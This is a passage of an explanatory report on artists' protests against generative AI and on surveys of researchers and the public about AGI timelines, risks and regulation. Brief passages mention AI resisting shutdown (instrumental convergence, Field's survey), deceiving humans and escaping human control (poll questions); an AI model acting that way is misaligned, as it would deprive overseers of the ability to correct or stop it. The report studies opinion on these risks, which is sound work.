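San Diego Comic-Con, the largest comics convention in the United States, had allowed AI-generated images in its art show under strict conditions. Exhibitors could not sell them, had to label them as made by AI, and had to name any artist whose style they had asked the AI to imitate. In January 2026 the illustrator Karla Ortiz drew attention to these rules. The comics writer Greg Pak and others emailed the organisers to complain, and within a day the organisers had banned anything made "either partially or wholly" by AI, in the wording published by Cartoon Brew.

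The old rule already kept generated pictures from taking sales at the show and required credit. Artists objected anyway, so money and credit can't have been all they wanted. Some probably saw displaying the pictures at all as an endorsement of tools that were taking away their work elsewhere. 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback* notes that jobs were disappearing as film and game studios adopted generative AI.

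That autumn Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, proposed terms that could have let its software collect material from websites linked to business accounts, including artists' portfolios and shops. Megan Wimberley, who founded Cowgirl Artists of America, called on artists not to post on Meta's platforms from 30 October to 6 November. Some left for good. Samantha Waldron, a photographer in Wisconsin, deleted her Facebook pages and most of her Instagram posts. On 5 November Meta suspended the plan indefinitely. The artists' protest may not have been the main reason, since Clubic's *Instagram et Facebook perdent des artistes à cause de l’IA* records that a court in Oslo had blocked the terms in Norway a week earlier, at the request of ten press groups.

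Artists who leave Instagram or Facebook lose customers, so leaving is stronger evidence of feeling than posting a crossed-out logo. But staying also carried risks. Andrew Scott, an artist in Rochester, New York, found that someone had used his work as the starting point for AI videos, one of which drew 50 million views. He confronted the person and warned that this could harm his business, but the videos kept coming, according to IBTimes UK's *Artists Flee Instagram and Facebook in AI Theft Revolt*.

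Artists who don't use image generators can also be suspected of using them. The wildlife photographer Alex Marine spent two days near Utah's Great Salt Lake waiting to photograph a rock wren in good light, and Instagram labelled the picture "likely made with AI". When a reporter from Tampa Bay 28 asked to see the original, Marine found that his only edit had been to crop it. Software made that mistake, but people make it too, and it becomes easier to make as generators improve. Bans make such mistakes more harmful. Comic-Con's rule leaves disputed cases to a single coordinator, so an honest artist whom the coordinator disbelieves has nowhere to appeal.

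### Why artists don't want the help

Defenders of the tools often say that artists can use them to automate the dull parts of the job. Crabapple thought this showed how little they understood. "Art is not scrubbing toilets," she wrote, and artists love the work too much to hand it over. She expected the only job left to be removing odd growths from generated noses. Generators no longer make that kind of mistake very often, so that job was temporary too, but her main objection was that she wanted to draw, which did not depend on how well the generators worked.

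Other artists found that image generators gave them more to do. One who wrote for Eye magazine (2023) could barely sleep because Midjourney gave them so many ideas, and received increasingly vitriolic replies from opponents. The writer felt little ownership of the pictures and couldn't decide whether they were art. Nick Dwyer, a fine arts student at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, had used AI in his work since 2017. He exhibited 160 generated images about what he described as his own AI psychosis, a delusional state brought on by using chatbots. Futurism's *Furious Protestor Tears AI-Generated Art Off Wall of Exhibit* reports that in January 2026 another student tore at least 57 of them off the wall and chewed them up.

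Dwyer had chosen his subject and had something to say about it. A freelance illustrator whose client wants ten cheap pictures by Friday has less choice about how to work. Many disagreements among artists stem from this difference in position, and Crabapple complained to Document Journal (2023) that the debate kept overlooking it. A gallery artist may sell one piece to a rich collector, while an illustrator makes many drawings for little money each. Crabapple compared ignoring this difference to expecting the man who hems your trousers to share Alexander McQueen's economic interests.

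### What licences and money would settle

Artists' objections to the use of their work without permission are largely separate from their objections to losing income. Artists could still lose income if developers trained only on licensed pictures, and a fund or union agreement that protected their incomes would not by itself stop developers from using their work without permission.

| Objection | If developers licensed every training picture | If artists kept their incomes |
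|---|---|---|
| Use without consent | Mostly settled | Remains |
| Imitation of a personal style | Remains where users train models themselves | Remains |
| Loss of paid work | Remains, less any fees | Settled as far as money goes |
| A flood of cheap pictures | Remains | Remains, but costs artists less |
| False accusations | Remains | Remains |
| Loss of the craft's meaning | Remains | Depends on the artist |

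Licensing would not always help the person who drew the picture. Disney, for example, could license Mengert's Disney illustrations without asking her. The fees might also be small. At a dollar for each of the 5.8 billion images listed in LAION's collection, a developer would pay $5.8 billion, but an illustrator with 500 pictures in it would receive $500. Crabapple wanted developers to start again with voluntarily submitted work, but a generator trained that way would still produce pictures faster than any illustrator.

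The last row is uncertain because illustrators want different things. Sandberg guessed that many regard commissions as a chore that pays for their real work and would happily take the cash instead. For others, the commissioned drawing is the real work, or the way they learn. Beginners have the most to lose, partly because replacing their income would not replace the practice. Rob Biddulph, a British children's illustrator, said in TechRadar's *‘I think that's a fight worth having’* that an established artist might get fewer commissions, while someone starting out might never get the chance to build a career.

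Campaigners nevertheless concentrate on licences. In January 2026, about 800 artists, writers, actors and musicians backed a campaign called Stealing Isn't Innovation, which asked for licensing agreements, stronger copyright enforcement and a right to opt out, according to The News International. One likely reason for this focus is that copyright law already recognises complaints about copying, and several artists had sued over it by early 2023, whereas no law guarantees that illustrators will be needed. The campaign's backers also include the Recording Industry Association of America, whose members own many copyrights and would collect the licensing fees.

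### A product on sale

None of the artists in the disputes of 2022 said they were worried about AGI. Mengert talked about her name, Rutkowski about his search results, and the ArtStation protesters about a website's front page. Palmer wrote that "this thing wants our jobs" about a program that people could already use. A machine that did only their work was enough to worry these artists, whether or not machines would ever do all intellectual work.

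Artists did make forecasts, but by extending what they could already see. Rutkowski had seen a month of copies and asked what would happen in a year. Crabapple predicted that a tiny elite of illustrators would stay in business and everyone else would be gone. Her forecast is as bleak as anything AI company leaders have said about office workers, but it concerns one occupation and is based on the book covers and editorial pictures that generators were already producing. The man who won the prize made the most sweeping statement, that humans had lost.

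By 2026 some artists had begun to discuss AI's broader effects. In Ta Nea's *ΑΙ, όπως λέμε «ληστεία έργων τέχνης»* (2026), an illustrator first describes the odd, lifeless copies of their own work that appeared in 2022, then colleagues without jobs and beginners without first commissions, and finally a world with no meaningful work or real communities, only machines communicating with one another. The strangers the campaigner interviewed on the way to Berkeley also disliked a very similar world, but the campaigner had to ask them to imagine it.

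## Surveys of AI researchers: when they expect AGI and how they regard it

AI researchers work closely with the technology, but in the largest survey of the field, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. The rest still gave dates, and small changes to the question shifted the answers by decades.

### How 2,778 researchers became one forecast

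Grace and colleagues ran that survey in October 2023 and published it in a journal two years later. They listed about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of these, 2,778 (15%) took part.

People who worry about AI might have been keener to reply, so the team kept the invitation vague about the subject. It also offered everyone $50, because payment had increased responses in a trial run. The researchers checked whether people who replied differed from those who didn't, and found no large differences. The 7.6% figure is also evidence against this bias, because a sample full of campaigners would have included many more people who had thought hard about the question.

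Half the respondents said how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely (fixed probabilities), and half said how likely it was within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years (fixed years). Either way, each person supplied three points on a graph of probability against time. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points (a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100%) and then averaged the curves:

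group's probability by year *t* = average of all respondents' probabilities by year *t*

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It can differ from the typical respondent's own 50% date because firm sceptics pull the average down. If one person in five says that a milestone will never happen, that person's probability stays at zero, and the other four must average 62.5% for the group to reach 50%. Grace and colleagues kept such answers in and entered "never" as 100 million years.

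The average also combines answers to both forms of the question, although respondents given fixed years put HLMI twice as far away as those given fixed probabilities. No respondent was asked for the combined date, and possibly few believed it.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The wording of the milestone mattered even more. Some respondents estimated a date for HLMI, which covers every task, and others for full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. AI Impacts had also asked both questions in 2016 and 2022.

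| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are very hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than any person can also do the surgeon's job. Full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Neither question was about adoption, and both included an instruction to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The survey software assigned the questions at random, so one group being more cautious can't explain the gap either.

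Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. That might account for some of the gap, but respondents would have to think disaster very likely for it to account for all 69 years. The other difference seems a more promising explanation. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract.

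The averaging may also widen the gap. If more people answered "never" about occupations than about tasks, the group's 50% date for occupations would be much later, even if everyone else gave similar answers to both questions.

A third, indirect estimate came from respondents' answers about how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they started working in it. A person who had seen a third of the distance covered in ten years would, at that pace, expect the rest to take another twenty. The median answer implied 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This gives some reason to prefer the HLMI date. But respondents' opinions are not settled, since their forecasts differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about "tasks" or "occupations".

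Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, after shifting by only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Over the same period, the forecast dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers seem to have changed their views of the distant future far more than their expectations for particular tasks in the near term. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the two that AI Impacts had surveyed before gave much the same answers as everyone else.

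Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove a publishable theorem or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI did the mathematics less than three years later.

### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of experts every month, with new questions each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and to about a thousand members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and wrote out their reasons, so their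 answers are more considered than those AI Impacts collected.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises the panel's eighth round, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in which the panel gave its date for AGI. To count as AGI, a system on sale must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. It must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A note to the article describes AGI differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. A panellist using the note's description could reasonably have given a different date.

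The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. If it did happen, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, but their date was 2047.

It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, since the medians may come from different people.)

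The panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a person, while Grace and colleagues' HLMI must do everything, and more cheaply than people. Yet the experts surveyed in 2026 expected the panel's easier milestone to arrive later than 2047, the year by which researchers surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI. This may be because AGI counts in the panel's question only once most of the panel agrees that it has arrived, and experts can argue about that for years. Jensen Huang had already declared AGI achieved a month before the round opened. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, but that is probably not the reason for the later date, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between professions.

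According to Murphy and colleagues, leaders of AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, far outside this range. Most of the panel rejected such dates. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. About half the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The public expected slower progress than the experts on most questions.

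| Question to the panel in 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| How important will AI be by 2040, on a ten-point scale? | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| How likely is AI to cause a major harm event by 2050? | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

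The ten-point scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters moved up by 0.39, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. The question on harm comes from the ninth round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and refers to an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Members of the public expected AI to have a smaller effect than the experts did, including less of this kind of harm, but they liked the prospect less.

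### What 23% meant

The panel's most disputed figure concerned three scenarios the institute described for the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer. In the slow one, it is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

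Critics on an online forum pointed out that panellists had been asked to predict a vote, not to give those chances. They had estimated what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A predicted vote share is different from a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

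Two panellists could both answer 23% even if only one of them sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. That panellist might see a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that everybody would choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. The other might be certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid".

One of the report's authors defended the method on the grounds that nobody can settle objectively whether progress was "rapid", whereas the institute can score and reward predictions of the panel's later verdict. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the answer still isn't a probability. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the sentence, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

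The critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option, since it included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers. The same author replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, so "slow" covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Calling that much progress "slow" may still have nudged respondents towards expecting more. But in the slow scenario AI also rarely produced new solutions to difficult problems, and by the autumn of 2026 AI had exceeded that, at least in mathematics.

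### Forecasts that have already come due

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In August and September 2025, it estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, about a year after the panel answered, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

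The experts' written reasons show where they went wrong. Those who gave high chances often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those who gave low chances ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. Their doubt was reasonable, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. But a rival company solved the problem, Navier–Stokes, at nearly the time he had predicted. Others thought that systems built on matching patterns could never be creative enough, an objection that looks weaker in hindsight. Some gave low numbers partly because nobody can receive the prize until at least two years after publication, so their forecasts may have reflected the prize rules as much as the mathematics.

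One event happening despite a 10% forecast proves little, but the panel's forecasts for FrontierMath missed in the same direction. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the benchmark's three easier tiers by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored above 90% on the hardest tier.

The pattern is similar for software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. When the panel's eighth round opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters predicted 3.5 and the public predicted 3. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which passed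 the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the experts'.

The experts' forecast of eight-hour tasks by 2030 also looks too late. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reported that public models had reached task lengths of up to 27 hours. That figure is for a newer set of tasks and for 50% success, which is much easier to achieve than 80%, so it doesn't test the forecast directly. METR also found that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the figure for 80% success grew at that pace from 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, it would have passed eight hours in about October 2026.

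The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in an earlier study, experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on all three of the AI tests that study examined.

Another group did better at forecasting a single year. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, invited anyone interested to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the participants as junior AI professionals and reports that their median forecasts were mostly right on tests related to AI research. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, although HLMI was defined here only as being better than people at every cognitive task. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

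These forecasters were a self-selected sample, and someone who is right about next year's test scores may still be wrong about when AI can do every job. A system can score 97% on a test and still fail at ordinary work that no test covers. Even so, the people who predicted later dates have repeatedly underestimated short-term progress. That is a reason to think the panel's date of 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show by how much.

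People who run AI companies also tend to say 2030. At the Cerebral Valley conference, more than 300 people, mostly AI company founders, predicted when the expert committee named in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI would declare that AGI had arrived. The most common answer was 2030, according to *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey*. Many of the respondents, like the heads of the largest AI companies, needed to raise money.

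### Hope and fear in the same person

Many AI researchers think advanced AI could have very good or very bad results. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was more likely to turn out well than badly for humanity. Nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Across all respondents, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and 38% put the chance at 10% or more.

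As with the dates, these small probabilities should not carry much weight. Grace and colleagues asked one group how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 47% put it at 10% or more. They asked another group how likely the same outcome was to result from people failing to control AI. The second question covers fewer possibilities, so the answers should have been lower, yet 51% put it at 10% or more. The difference is small enough to be chance, but respondents were plainly not working the figures out with much care.

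Seventy per cent of the researchers surveyed wanted society to give more priority to research on making AI safe, up from 49% in 2016. They disagreed about how fast AI should progress: 35% would have felt most hopeful if it progressed more slowly over the next five years, 39% if it progressed faster, and 27% were content with the current pace. More than half thought that other people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

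The 2026 panel linked the danger more closely to the speed of AI progress. In the ninth round, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which could fall far short of extinction. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that rapid progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt.

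The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the next round, which asked about benefits. The median expert predicted that rapid progress would raise American life expectancy to 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress was slow, and would more than double economic growth in rich countries. But people around the world rate their lives at an average of 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and most forecasts put that average at only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced. Forecasters pointed out that the financial crisis and COVID-19 had hardly moved it either. Some thought that the wealth would not reach most people, or that AI would leave them without a purpose.

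### A tool or an agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suspected that researchers with similar training disagree so much about the danger of AI because many of them don't know the arguments. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 experts took part. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

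A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI pursue what people want, or had heard only the name. The same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea behind Gates's argument that an AI would try to avoid being shut down. Field overstates this ignorance in the abstract, writing that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, when that was the share who knew it well or fairly well.

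Field found that experts tended to hold one of two views. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and that people could always turn off, and they thought talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety and wanted AGI sooner. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

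Field concluded that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the same pattern would appear if sceptics saw no point in reading about a danger they didn't believe in. The correlations were also modest. The strongest, between knowing about instrumental convergence and doubting that an off switch would work, was 0.30, so one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. The sample's few safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's study, knew the terms and worried about the risks, so including them strengthens the pattern.

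Field's survey included a small test of whether experts were calm because they didn't know the arguments. Each expert read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If unfamiliarity explained the calm, a good argument should have alarmed them. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the passages were too small to distinguish from chance. The test doesn't rule out Field's explanation, because only 87 people reached this part of the survey and one short passage can do little to make up for years of not reading about a subject. But the result gives campaigners little reason to expect that a reading list would change many minds.

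Of the experts surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since a person can think the risks are generally overstated and still want researchers to be concerned about them.

### How much AGI is on researchers' minds

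Many researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. A 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) polled 475 people, two-thirds of them academics, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. According to van der Weij, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. In Field's earlier survey, only 27% of experts agreed that existing methods could produce AGI.

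A researcher can believe that bigger versions of today's systems won't be enough for AGI and still expect someone to find the missing idea next year, so this isn't a forecast that AGI is far away. AI companies also keep changing their methods, so "current approaches" in 2025 don't cover everything that followed. The surveys suggest that many researchers see AGI as a goal other people are pursuing.

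An informal poll suggests that some AI researchers had barely heard of AGI in late 2024. *My hobby* describes stopping 38 people in the hall at the NeurIPS conference and asking what the letters stood for, after its writer had claimed to friends that half the people there wouldn't know what AGI was. Of the 38, 24 (63%) knew. Others frowned, or guessed "artificial generative intelligence" or even "Amazon general intelligence".

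Even if the 38 had been a random sample, the true share could have been between about 47% and 77%, so the writer's original guess may have been right. Some attendees may also have known the idea but not the English abbreviation, since NeurIPS draws people from all over the world. The writer repeated the poll with 115 people in 2025. A separate poll of 21 people at another AI conference that year found a median p(doom) of 10%, which is alarming for a group that may not discuss the subject much.

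People who think about AGI all the time can easily forget how unusual that is. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that volunteers predicted AI's 2025 results on technical tests very well but overestimated how much AI would be on the public's mind.

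## Polls of the public: whether AGI is coming, and whether people want it

In the autumn of 2025, 49% of American adults thought "expert-level AI", something like AGI, would exist within two years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). But when the blogger behind *My hobby* paid a polling service to ask Americans about AGI in mid-2025, only 25% thought it would ever be possible. The blogger asked again about half a year later and got 35%.

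Other polls gave different answers again. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, report that 28.4% of Swedes expected AI to match people at every type of job. The Sentience Institute, which studies how people see the moral status of AI, asked Americans in 2023 when AGI would arrive, and the median answer was two years. In a poll by the research firm Public First, 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, according to Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*

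| Poll | Who answered | What they heard | What they had to say | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | A long description of AI that works alone and matches skilled experts at many tasks | When developers will build it, from "already exists" to "never", or "not sure" | 49% within two years |
| *My hobby* | Paid US online respondents, 2025 | A description of superhuman AI | Whether it is possible | 25%, later 35% |
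| Fors Connolly and colleagues | 1,026 Swedes from a random sample, 2024 | "Computers or robots that can perform all types of jobs as well as humans" | Will or will not happen, and if so when | 28.4% said it will |
| Sentience Institute | US adults, 2023 | The term AGI, with no definition | When it will arrive | Median of two years |
| Dupont and colleagues | US adults, 2024 | AI with a human level of intelligence | When it will arrive | 55% by the end of the 2030s |

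The gap between 49% and 25% can't have arisen mainly because the blogger described a more powerful machine. The Future of Life Institute also asked about "superhuman AI", its term for superintelligence, and 49% expected that within five years.

The lead-up to the question probably mattered more. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the firm that ran the institute's poll, shows that respondents were first told that expert-level AI would run research projects, treat patients and draft contracts, and that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on it. Then they rated a list of its benefits and a list of its risks. By the time they were asked when it would arrive, they had spent several minutes treating it as a product in development. They could still answer "never", but very few did. The blogger's respondents, by contrast, had to decide whether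 expert-level AI was possible at all.

The answer options also widened the gap between the two results. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is already as good as an expert could choose "already exists", and it is unclear from the institute's summary whether the 49% includes those people. The strangers interviewed on the way to Berkeley mostly thought AGI had arrived or nearly had, so many respondents could have chosen that answer. The other 75% in the blogger's poll did not necessarily think AGI was impossible, since a large share of people were undecided on most of the blogger's questions about future technology.

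The same person can give both kinds of answer. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) lists the results of an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, which asked 1,770 Americans how likely they thought various statements about AI were. In the poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people couldn't control it. At least 24% must have called both likely. A person could defend that combination, for instance by imagining millions of machines no cleverer than we are, but people more probably judged each statement separately and found each one plausible. If Yahoo had published only the first figure, readers would have concluded that most Americans dismiss superintelligence.

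The Swedish figure looks low partly because respondents had no "not sure" option, so the 72% who said it would not happen include people who didn't know. The question also covered every type of job, and Grace and colleagues had found that researchers gave much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect their own wording had the same effect. More respondents, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job.

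When a poll doesn't define AGI, people have to guess what it means. The Sentience Institute's respondents put AGI two years away, but both human-level AI and superintelligence five years away. Some may have taken "general" to mean "in general use". Their date for AGI passed in 2025, but their prediction can't be checked because nobody knows what they meant by the term.

Many Americans had no view on AGI until a pollster described it to them, so it would be wrong to say that half of them, or a quarter, "believe in" it. The public's slower forecasts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are also hard to reconcile with AGI in two years.

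### Whether to build it

People are more consistent about what they want. In the blogger's poll, 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% a bad one. For AI that improves itself, 12% were in favour and 69% against. In 2024, Dupont and colleagues found 23% in favour of trying to create a superintelligence. That year, 44% of Americans said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were aiming for it. The two polls are too different to show that support has fallen sharply, but in both only a minority was in favour.

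Many Americans do not oppose AI as such. In a 2026 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits, and 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it.

The Future of Life Institute found that 57% of adults opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, with 17% saying nobody should ever develop it and 40% wanting developers to wait until it was proven safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 64% were opposed, including 30% who said nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted either technology developed as quickly as possible.

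Support for an outright ban depends almost entirely on the alternative people are offered. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 63% of respondents supported banning AGI that is smarter than humans. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, and published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
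|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban in these questions was temporary and would last until research proved the systems safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was safety standards. People who support a ban in an ordinary poll may therefore mean that they don't want AI companies left unregulated. The institute found the same pattern with data centres. 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the only alternative was having one with no AI rules, but 38% did when the data centre came with safety rules.

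Support for a pause falls in the same way. The Future of Life Institute found 64% in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports a poll that offered four options for the pace of development. Only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that month, reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely.

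Regulation, by contrast, has majority support however pollsters ask about it. The AI Policy Institute tried eight wordings, and support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

The exact size of the majority is less reliable, because it depends on how the question is worded. The Sentience Institute found that 71% supported government regulation to slow AI down. When it asked whether people opposed such regulation, 37% did, so at most 63% could have been in favour, at least eight points fewer.

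Mentioning China makes a bigger difference. Dupont and colleagues asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that meant countries like China taking the lead. 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsible development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters in the Fox poll could choose caution without accepting that America would fall behind. In the CBS poll, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and most also wanted it to slow down.

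### Who paid, and whether it mattered

Several of these polls came from groups with a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. The AI Policy Institute wrote its own questionnaire and made some options more attractive than others. The safety standards came with a promise to stop people using AI to make biological weapons, while the "no regulation" option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Few voters will turn down protection from biological weapons when it seems to have no drawback. The same survey's most quoted result, that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, comes from a statement that people could only agree or disagree with, and it's hard to see why anyone would disagree.

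The AI Policy Institute defends its methods by pointing out that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. That is good evidence that the institute's respondents were not unusual. But the results can't show whether the wording of the questions influenced the answers, because YouGov used the same wording.

Sponsors can also build a result into their analysis unintentionally. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do, and found that 71% of high scorers opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45% of low scorers. But two of the abilities that counted towards the score were deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down, so people who already believed AI was dangerous were likely to score higher. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that knowledge makes people cautious. Respondents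 who called themselves advanced or expert were more supportive of letting companies press ahead.

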